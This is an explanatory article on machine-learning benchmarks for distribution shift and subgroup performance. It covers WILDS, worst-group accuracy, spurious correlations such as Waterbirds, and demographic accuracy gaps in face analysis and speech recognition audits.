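# Testing AI models by subpopulation and domain: WILDS and other distribution-shift benchmarks

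## What subgroup and domain benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a shared dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare machine learning models. Most benchmarks give each model one number, such as the share of test examples it gets right. Subgroup and domain benchmarks include a source or an attribute for every example, such as the hospital a tissue slide came from or the region a satellite image shows, so that researchers can score a model separately on each part of the data.

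*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) presented a widely used collection of this kind. One of its ten datasets contains satellite images from more than 200 countries, to be sorted into 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping mall or school. The team trained a classifier on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 and later. It correctly classified 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

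### The assumption behind an ordinary test

Engineers usually test a model by first splitting the available data at random into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the largest part, the training set. They use the validation set to choose hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate) and to decide when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use the model's accuracy on it to estimate accuracy on data not yet collected. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that the whole field depends on.

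The estimate depends on the assumption that all examples, including future ones, are independent draws from a single probability distribution, abbreviated i.i.d. for "independent and identically distributed". Shuffling a dataset before splitting it makes the training and test portions alike, but it doesn't make the dataset resemble the data the model will encounter in use. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to WILDS gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many others. This kind of difference between the data a model learned from and the data people test or use it on is called a distribution shift.

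### Data as a mixture of domains

"The data are different" covers almost anything, so Koh and colleagues narrow it down. They write each data point as a triple $(x, y, d)$. Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct answer and $d$ is the domain, a label for the source or condition that some data points share. In the satellite dataset $x$ is the image, $y$ is the land use and $d$ is the year and region. Every domain has its own fixed distribution $P_d$, and the training and test data are two mixtures of these distributions:

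$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

The weights $q_d$ are nonnegative and sum to one. Drawing a training example means picking a domain $d$ with probability $q_d^{\text{train}}$ and then picking an example from that domain, so a domain with training weight zero contributes no training examples. The training and test distributions differ only in these weights.

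The formula simplifies by keeping $P_d$ fixed. A hospital that buys a new slide scanner therefore has to count as a new domain, or the formula doesn't cover the change. The satellite dataset handles this by making the year part of $d$. The formula also doesn't specify how domains differ. The inputs may look different, some answers may be more common, or the same input may have a different correct answer.

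The weights matter for training too. Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Grouping the terms by domain rewrites the average as $\sum_d (n_d/n)\,\hat R_d$, where $n_d$ is the number of training examples from domain $d$ and $\hat R_d$ is the average loss on them. A region that supplies 2% of the images therefore gets 2% of the weight. This weighting is right if future images arrive in the same proportions and the goal is low average error.

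*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) describes two ways a model can fail when the proportions of domains change. The model may never properly learn the features that predict the answer in a rare domain, or it may rely on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the common domains but not elsewhere.

ERM does not use $d$, but other training methods do, so WILDS supplies the domain label of every training example. At test time the model gets either $x$ alone or both $x$ and $d$, depending on the application. Evaluators need the domain labels either way. Many papers call them group labels, and Crasto and Rolf use "domain" and "group" interchangeably. It helps to reserve "group" (or "subpopulation") for a part of the data with a common attribute, such as comments that mention a religion. Researchers often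 define a group more narrowly, by both an attribute and the correct answer, such as toxic comments that mention a religion.

### New domains, changed proportions, or both

In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from the training data. Formally, $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} = \emptyset$, where $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}$ are the sets of domains with positive weight in training and in testing. For example, the WILDS dataset Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the model predicts whether a patch contains tumour. Training and test patches come from different hospitals. No model could do well on arbitrary new domains, so the task is reasonable only because hospitals resemble one another. They differ mostly in how they stain their slides, and a training set from several hospitals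 contains some of that variation. The usual goal is a low average error on the new domains.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy without the shift under study, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy with it. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much accuracy a model loses when the hospital changes. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, an ERM model reached 93.2% on unseen patches from its training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new hospital. Researchers should always state which ID data they used for the comparison. Here the two figures come from different hospitals' slides, so part of the 23-point gap could exist because the new hospital's slides are harder for any model.

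In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training ($\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$), but the proportions differ. The WILDS example is CivilComments, in which a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. Its domain labels record which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions, including female, Muslim and Black. The standard model classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly, but only 56.0% in its worst group. The test set has about the same mix of groups as the training set, so the shift comes from scoring each group separately, as if it made up the whole test set.

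The usual goal in this setting is low error on the worst group, and the mixture formula gives a reason for it. Let $R_d$ be the model's error rate in domain $d$. Its error on a test mixture is then $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} R_d$, and often nobody knows the test weights in advance. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when all the weight falls on one domain:

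$$\max_{q} \sum_d q_d R_d = \max_d R_d.$$

The worst group's error is an upper bound on the error for any mixture of the known groups. It also matters when the groups' proportions are known, because a filter that flags harmless comments for mentioning Black people does harm no matter how rare such comments are in the data.

Researchers define subpopulation shift differently. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) defines it broadly, as a change in subgroup proportions between training and test. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) ties the term to spurious correlations. Its example is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the model has to recognise blond hair. Very few of the blond people are men, so models typically learn to use "man" as a cue that someone isn't blond, and the minority group is the people for whom that cue gives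 the wrong answer. The broad definition includes this case, as well as groups on which models do badly for other reasons, such as having too few examples.

Many real problems are neither purely domain generalization nor purely subpopulation shift. For example, a test domain may appear in training so rarely that it is effectively new. Koh and colleagues call such cases hybrid, and the satellite dataset is hybrid by design. It involves domain generalization over time because the test years never occur in training. It also involves subpopulation shift over regions, since all five world regions appear in both the training and test data and the goal is high accuracy in each.

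The models' low accuracy on later images from Africa shows up only when results are split by both region and year. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy on the later images was 55.7% for the Americas and 32.3% for Africa. On test images from before 2013, the same models scored 61.4% for the Americas and 69.1% for Africa. A test by region on images from the training years would have ranked Africa among the best regions. A test by year without regions would have shown a fairly modest fall, from 59.7% to 53.0%. The failure is hard to explain by a shortage of African training images alone, since the same training set was enough for the older African images.

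Newer models have raised scores on this dataset more than they have reduced the differences between regions. With ERM, Crasto and Rolf measured 67.1% on average and 47.6% in the worst region of the later images. These scores are about 14 and 15 points higher than the original model's, so the gap between the average and the worst region has narrowed only slightly, from 20.7 points to 19.5. Their best method for the worst region, which also uses each image's geographic coordinates, raised that region's score to 55.8% with almost the same average. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) starts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 68.6% on test images from the training years and 40.2% in the worst region of the later ones, while the best of the methods compared gave 69.2% and 42.8%.

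### From artificial to natural shifts

Before WILDS, most popular benchmarks for distribution shift created the shift artificially. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits so that colour can become a misleading clue to the digit. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather or compression artefacts to photographs from ImageNet, the standard image classification dataset. PACS instead splits unaltered images by style, so a model might train on cartoons and other stylised images and then be tested on photographs.

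With these datasets, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and, for noise or blur, can adjust the amount. When a model is moved to a new hospital, the staining, equipment and patients may all change at once, outside the experimenter's control. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that is robust to blur to handle these changes better.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the largest direct test of whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. A shift is synthetic if someone modified existing images to produce it, and natural if the images are unmodified. The researchers tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and measured robustness as accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected reproduction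 of the ImageNet test set, had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to cause mistakes. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it helped inconsistently. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it cut the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

This is good evidence against using an average over many corruptions as a stand-in for natural robustness, but weaker evidence about any single corruption. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites work in which robustness to synthetic blur predicted robustness to real blur very well, and it proposes a way to select corruptions that track natural shifts better than the standard sets do. Transfer seems most likely where the artificial change closely resembles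 the natural one. Koh and colleagues point to a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. The natural shifts in the ImageNet study were new photo collections and video frames, not changes in hospital, world region or demographic group, so the study supports the case for WILDS only indirectly.

WILDS takes its shifts from applications, and its makers designed the splits with specialists in each field. They kept only datasets where the shift substantially hurt standard models' performance, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often a change of domain does harm in general. The older benchmarks are still in use. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) tests its training method on Colored MNIST and CelebA, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) includes both PACS and WILDS datasets in its collection of 29.

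Some of the artificial benchmarks no longer test a distribution shift for models trained on web-scale data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression damage that ImageNet-C adds. Scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off among recent models, and it is unclear how much of their performance reflects robustness and how much reflects training on similar images. *LAION-C* therefore introduces six deliberately strange distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. A shift is a relation between two sets of data, so a fixed test set can stop being out-of-distribution when the training data changes. In the mixture formula, the weight of blurred photographs has risen from zero in ImageNet-era training data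 to a positive value in web-scale data.

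## How a good average can hide a failing group

Like its error rate, a model's average accuracy is a weighted average over groups. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the test examples and the model gets a fraction $a_g$ of them right, the average is

$$A = \sum_g w_g\, a_g.$$

A group with a small share therefore has little effect on the average, however badly the model does on it.

### What a given average rules out

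Take one group with share $w$ and accuracy $a$, and let $b$ be the accuracy on everyone else. Then $A = wa + (1-w)b$. Since $b$ is at most 1, $A \le wa + (1-w)$. Solving for $a$, and remembering that accuracy can't be negative, gives the lowest score the group can have:

$$a \;\ge\; \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-A}{w}\right).$$

For a given average, a group's accuracy is lowest when as many of the model's mistakes as possible fall inside it. Suppose a model averages 92% on 1,000 test examples, so it makes 80 mistakes. A group with a 5% share has 50 examples, and the model could get all of them wrong if it made only 30 mistakes on the other groups. A group with a 20% share has 200 examples, so even if all 80 mistakes fall in it, the model gets 120 right, or 60%.

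A model can fail completely on any group whose share of the test data is no larger than the overall error rate. With an average accuracy of 99%, accuracy on a group that makes up 5% of the data could still be as low as 80%.

The choice between two models can also turn on the group shares. Suppose a test set is 95% majority group and 5% minority group:

| | Majority group | Minority group | Average, 95/5 mix | Average, 50/50 mix |
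|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 92.25% | 67.5% |
| Model B | 93% | 70% | 91.85% | 81.5% |

Model A is 2 points better than model B on the majority group but 30 points worse on the minority group. A's average is 0.4 points higher on the original mix, which is 5% minority, and 14 points lower on an even mix. If $w$ is the minority's share, the averages tie when $2(1-w) = 30w$, or $w = 6.25\%$. At a 7% share, a leaderboard sorted by average would have put B first.

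### Too few training examples

A model can do badly on a group because it has seen too few examples of it. A rare group has little weight in standard training, and what the model learns from a few examples carries over less reliably to new ones. For this second effect, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume as a rule of thumb that a group's loss rises from training to test by about $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples and $C$ is a constant they tune. Under this rule, a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has ten times the rise.

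Large language models have the same problem with rare facts. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the expected size of a training update from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in the text. Updates from more common material can overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact. Larger models and datasets have raised average performance, but the gains are mostly on common facts. The survey cites a medical test in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant patient information. Some of those diseases may be harder to diagnose, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

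A failing group can also be large. In the New York police stop data that Koh and colleagues examined, more than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic pedestrians, yet the model predicted weapon possession less well for them than for white pedestrians. Training on more data from a group doesn't always help, because some gaps have causes other than poor training.

### Spurious correlation: the Waterbirds dataset

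A model can also fail on a group because it has learned a shortcut that works for the other groups. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They cut birds out of photographs that came with a pixel-level outline of each bird, then pasted them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appeared on the matching background.

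This makes four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Of the 4,795 images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, the largest group, and 56 show waterbirds on land, the smallest (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Change is Hard*).

A classifier that looks only at the background and ignores the bird would score 95% on data with the training proportions, but it would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. Those two groups together make up 5% of the data, so the classifier is exactly at the floor given by the formula. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each bird type on each background, partly to have enough images of the rare groups. The background-only classifier would score 50% there. They weight the groups by their training proportions in the averages they report.

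With standard training, a real image classifier averaged 97.3% but scored 60.0% in its worst group. It had classified nearly all of its training images correctly, including the rare ones, so the problem did not show up in its training accuracy. When the researchers stopped training after a few passes through the data, the model averaged 93.8% and scored only 6.7% in the worst group, close to the results of the imaginary background-only classifier. A plausible explanation is that the network picks up the background cue early and later memorises many of the exceptions, which helps only partly with new images.

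A model can rely on the background even when the bird's shape is enough to tell the answer. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reproduced this effect in a deliberately easy task. A linear classifier had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using features that were sufficient to do so perfectly. An extra feature, standing in for a background colour, agreed with the correct answer more often than not in training and always indicated the wrong answer in testing. Test accuracy fell as the training correlation grew stronger.

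Researchers have identified two reasons a model trained to recognize digits can rely on the image background when it matches the label in most examples. First, the model can use the background to help fit most examples and then fit the few exceptions separately, which takes less adjustment than learning the digit features well enough to classify every example. Second, under gradient descent, the usual training procedure, the model comes to rely on the background early because it helps with most examples, and this reliance fades slowly.

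Text can contain such shortcuts too. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words like "never" or "nobody" in contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues' standard model had an average accuracy of 82.5%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 65.7%.

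Scarcity and spurious correlation are hard to separate, because a stronger correlation leaves fewer exceptions to learn from. Yang and colleagues class Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation and imbalances between backgrounds and between the two types of bird. They class MultiNLI as having only an imbalance, although Sagawa and colleagues chose it for its spurious correlation. There is some evidence that group size matters on its own in Waterbirds. Even in a model trained to keep the loss low in every group, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest.

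### Face analysis

Waterbirds is artificial, but audits of commercial products found the same pattern. The best known, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of face images were poorly suited to this test. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin, so a classifier could have misclassified all of them and still scored 95.6%.

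They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Darker women made up 21.3% of the new set.

| | Overall accuracy | Error: darker women | Error: darker men | Error: lighter women | Error: lighter men |
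|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Between 61% and 72% of each service's errors were on darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by only gender or only skin type would have made the problem look smaller. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

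The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so image quality could have caused some of the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the 437 South African portraits separately, because these were of good quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Error rates for darker women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, while no other group's exceeded 5.7%. Only about 27 of these portraits were of lighter women, so their error rates of zero are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be explained by that imprecision. The results are good evidence of how much an overall score can conceal, but the tests took place in April and May 2017, so they don't show how accurate current products are.

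### Speech recognition

Speech recognition has more recent measurements. The usual score is the word error rate, which compares a machine's transcript with a human one:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the machine substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in the human transcript. A lower value is better.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The study used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched on the speaker's age and gender and on the clip's length. Averaged over the five services, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service, the best overall, had error rates of 27%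 and 15%.

These averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, the transcripts were useless for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

The error rate for Black speakers is also an average over different groups. The Black speakers came from three places in the eastern United States, and the white speakers came from two in California. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina, but 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In a hand-coded sample of clips, the Rochester speakers used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English.

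*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, by Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), found a smaller difference. Across four commercial services, the mean error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for Caucasian American speakers. Amazon's rates were 9% and 7%. IBM's rate was 21% for both groups, but 35% for the study's Mexican American speakers. The study had only four speakers per group, who read out word lists, so it is weak evidence about any one service. It tested the services in 2022 and doesn't show how they perform now.

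Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) give a better picture of current models in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. They tested nine openly available models on Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset of about 26,000 recordings of US speakers. The speakers read the same prompted sentences, so differences in what they said can't explain differences in the scores. In all nine models, Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups.

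The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an overall error rate of 4.7%, with 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. This gap is smaller in percentage points than the one in Koenecke and colleagues' audit (under 6, compared with 16) but larger as a ratio (about 3 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1), so whether a gap has narrowed can depend on the measure. The two studies used very different speech, so they don't establish a trend.

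In this study, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had similar error rates for Black speakers (10.3%) and white speakers (9.4%), with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. However, its highest error rate among the seven ethnic groups was still about three times its lowest. Wav2Vec2, the oldest type of model tested, had the smallest ratio between the highest and lowest rates, 1.58, because its error rates were high for every group, including 41.6% for Black speakers.

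A model's error rate can also rise for one group while the average improves. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) studied pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. They built a speech recogniser from the large version of Whisper's audio encoder and a language model, removed the top two of the encoder's 32 layers, and retrained the component that connects the two models. On Fair-Speech, the overall error rate fell slightly, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

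Black speakers supplied 30% of the recordings, a large share, but a 2.5-point improvement for Native American speakers and smaller ones for other groups outweighed the loss. The researchers trained each version only once, so another training run might give a somewhat different result at this first step. The pattern is much clearer when more layers are removed. With eight layers gone, the error rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, and the gap between them had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points.

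Pruning didn't widen every gap. The difference between the lowest and highest socioeconomic groups stayed roughly steady, and on another dataset the gaps between English accents remained but didn't clearly grow. With the two smaller Whisper encoders, the first pruning step visibly raised the overall error rate, so the average didn't hide the damage.

### Place and time

Performance gaps between places vary in size. The satellite images in WILDS show a large gap between regions, which newer models have narrowed only slightly. Koh and colleagues found a much smaller gap for object recognition in photographs taken from cars. They trained a model on images from New York to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, were present. It scored 87.9% on new images from New York and 86.9% on images from California. The two states are far more alike than many pairs of countries,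 and detecting whether a picture contains a car is easy. Koh and colleagues expect harder tasks, such as marking each object's exact position, to be a better test.

With the same photographs, a model trained on a roughly even mix of daytime and non-daytime images did no worse on the non-daytime ones. It scored 89.7% on them, compared with 87.1% on a similar mix.

Product reviews changed little over the years. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written up to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Its accuracy averaged 76.0% and was 75.4% in the worst year. A model trained on reviews from the later years was at most 1.1 points more accurate in any of those years.

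## Choosing the domains and groups to test

Researchers can find failures only on the domains and groups that a benchmark's designers chose to label. WILDS's choices are unusually easy to examine because Koh and colleagues published their criteria and described several of the datasets they rejected. For example, they left out driving photographs and reviews sorted by year because the shift reduced their models' accuracy so little.

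### The WILDS criteria

A dataset had to meet three criteria to be included in WILDS. The shift had to lower performance substantially, the test had to resemble a real use, and the training data had to contain information a method could use to learn to handle the shift.

WILDS includes a dataset of Amazon reviews but leaves out a similar one from Yelp, where the performance drop was smaller. Both datasets identify the reviewer, so researchers can measure a star-rating model's accuracy on each reviewer separately. Even if a model were equally accurate for everyone, its measured accuracy would be low for some reviewers by chance. On Amazon, chance alone would have put accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile at 65.4%, but the actual figure was 53.8%. On Yelp, the two figures were 60.1% and 56.0%.

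WILDS considers the data, the task and the split separately when judging relevance. Photos from wildlife cameras are realistic data, but naming the species in a single photo is a slightly less realistic task, because ecologists may want to know how many animals of each species there are. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it at night is an unrealistic split, because any reasonable training set for a real product would include night photos.

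The application also determined whether the test domains should be new to the model. Wildlife researchers keep installing cameras and Amazon keeps gaining customers, so WILDS tests on cameras and reviewers that are not in the training data. Comments that mention a minority are usually scarce in training data but rarely missing, so CivilComments tests subpopulation shift instead.

Koh and colleagues call the third criterion potential leverage. Every training set covers several domains so that a method can learn what varies between them, such as the staining in Camelyon17. A dataset on where proteins bind to DNA did poorly on this criterion. The team could not train one model that worked well across cell types, even when the training data included all of them, so a better method for handling shifts would probably not have helped.

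These are the ten datasets that passed:

| Dataset | Input | Model predicts | Domain | Number of domains | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Wildlife camera photo | Animal species | Camera | 323 | Domain generalization |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a tissue slide | Tumour or not | Hospital | 5 | Domain generalization |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment | Experimental batch | 51 | Domain generalization |
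| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule | Results of 128 lab tests | Scaffold (molecules of similar structure) | 120,084 | Domain generalization |
| GlobalWheat | Photo of a wheat field | Positions of wheat heads | Photo session (place, time and sensor) | 47 | Domain generalization |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned, with label | 16 | Subpopulation shift |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Building or land use | Year and region | 16 × 5 | Hybrid |
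| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Asset wealth | Country, urban or rural | 23 × 2 | Hybrid |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer | 3,920 | Hybrid |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token | Code repository | 8,421 | Hybrid |

The number for Amazon is the sum of the reviewers in the training, validation and test sets. The overview in the WILDS paper gives 2,586, which appears to leave out one set of 1,334 reviewers.

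### Hospitals, identity mentions and reviewers

The patches in Camelyon17 come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the out-of-distribution validation data, and the fifth supplies the test data. The original Camelyon17 challenge had slides from all five hospitals in both its training and test sets, so it did not measure how well a model transfers to a new hospital.

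Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Standard models scored about 15 points lower there than at the validation hospital. This choice makes the test demanding, but a score at one unusual hospital is a poor estimate of how a model would do at a typical new one. The 85,054 test patches also come from only ten slides, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent patches would. The hospital label alone can't separate the effect of staining from the effects of other differences, such as scanners or patients.

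In CivilComments, the eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. The labels describe who a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so they work for anonymous comments. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment, and the majority decided both whether it was toxic and which identities it mentioned. Splitting the comments for each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups. A comment that mentions a Black woman counts under both Black and female, and many comments mention none of the eight identities.

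The team changed the original data to make these groups large enough to score. They tripled the size of the test set, merged five smaller categories (including bisexual and transgender) into LGBTQ, and merged Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and a leftover category into "other religions". They dropped the group for mentions of mental illness because it had too little data. The smallest remaining group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 test examples.

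Amazon has thousands of reviewers, which puts it at the opposite extreme from Camelyon17. Each reviewer in the test set contributes exactly 75 reviews. At an accuracy of 72%, about the average on this dataset, the 95% margin of error for one reviewer is plus or minus 10 points. The lowest accuracy among 1,334 reviewers would partly reflect bad luck, which is one reason to use the 10th percentile instead. To have enough reviews for each person, the team sampled only from people with at least 150 reviews left after filtering.

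### Ways to define a group

In CivilComments, defining groups partly by the correct answer can reverse a ranking. The table below uses accuracies that Koh and colleagues report for models trained to balance their losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. The first column is the average of the other two, weighted by group size.

| Comments that mention | All | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 90.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
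| Other religions | 85.1% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| LGBTQ | 75.4% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Black | 74.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

When groups are defined by identity alone, the models are more accurate on comments that mention Christians than on those that mention any of the other seven identities. Splitting each identity into toxic and non-toxic comments gives 16 groups, and the models are least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians. These make up only 9% of the comments that mention Christians, so they hardly affect the accuracy for that identity as a whole. The models miss many of these toxic comments and wrongly flag many harmless comments that mention Black people. A moderator would want to know about both problems because they need different corrections.

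Dividing the data into smaller groups makes each estimate less precise. The margin of error is about half a percentage point for all 13,361 comments that mention Christians and 2.5 points for the 1,260 toxic ones.

Crossing two attributes, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with gender and skin type, can expose a failure that looks milder with either attribute alone. But the number of groups grows quickly. Eight identities, each mentioned or not, give $2^8 = 256$ combinations, or 512 when each is split by whether the comment is toxic. If mentions were independent, about 127 of the 133,782 test comments would mention both a Black identity and a religion in the "other religions" category, and perhaps 30 of those would be toxic. At 70% accuracy on 30 comments, the margin of error is about 16 points. Koh and colleagues say that accuracy on such combinations is difficult to estimate from this data, and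 suggest generating extra comments from templates. This would make the groups larger, but generated comments may be easier or harder to classify than those people write.

Coarse groups are large enough to score precisely, but each group's accuracy is an average that can hide poor results for part of the group. FMoW has one score for all of Africa, so good results in one country could offset bad results in another. Similarly, the score for the merged LGBTQ group doesn't show whether a model classifies comments about transgender people less accurately than comments about gay people.

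Other domains are too fine to score separately. OGB-MolPCBA has fewer than four molecules per scaffold on average, so a score for each scaffold would be meaningless. The scaffolds are still useful for splitting the data, since they keep molecules with similar structures from appearing in both training and testing. Domain size can also vary greatly within one dataset. The cameras in iWildCam took between 1 and 8,494 photos each, with a median of 194.

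The last choice is whether one example may belong to several groups. Exclusive groups fit the mixture formula, and many training methods require them. Overlapping groups don't reduce sample sizes, because each group keeps every relevant example, but one difficult comment can lower several groups' scores.

Yang and colleagues apparently made the CivilComments groups exclusive by counting some comments more than once. Their test set has 71,854 examples, which is the sum of the sizes of the 16 overlapping groups in WILDS. That total would count a comment twice if it mentions two identities and omit it if it mentions none. Average accuracy on this version therefore isn't comparable with average accuracy on the WILDS version, even though the datasets have the same name.

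### Four types of subpopulation shift

After choosing groups, researchers can compare how often each appears in training and in testing. Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of difference. The distinction matters because the training methods they tested mostly helped with two types, spurious correlations and class imbalance.

They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which indicate the correct class, and attributes $a$, which don't. In Waterbirds, the core features are the bird's shape and plumage, and the attribute is the background. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ given the input is $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)/P(x)$. Writing $x$ as the pair $(x_{\text{core}}, a)$ and splitting each joint probability into two factors gives

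$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the bird itself points to a class, and Yang and colleagues assume that it stays the same between training and testing. The second is above 1 if the background is more common with class $y$ than the bird's appearance alone would suggest. The third is the frequency of the class. Changes in the second and third factors produce the four types:

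| Type | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$: an attribute is much more common with one class | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$: one attribute value is much more common than another | The two are equal |
| Class imbalance | $P(y) \gg P(y')$: one class is much more common than another | The two are equal |
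| Attribute generalization | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for some attribute value | The value occurs |

A dataset can have several types of shift at once. Attribute generalization counts as subpopulation shift in this scheme, although testing on an attribute value absent from training is close to domain generalization.

The formula describes how the data are skewed, but explaining why a model learns the skew requires a separate account of training. If a bird's appearance fully determines its class, knowing the class adds no information beyond the appearance, and the second factor equals 1 for the correct class. An ideal classifier would then ignore the background, however strongly it correlated with the class. Real networks still use spurious correlations in such cases, as Nagarajan and colleagues found with their easily separable digits.

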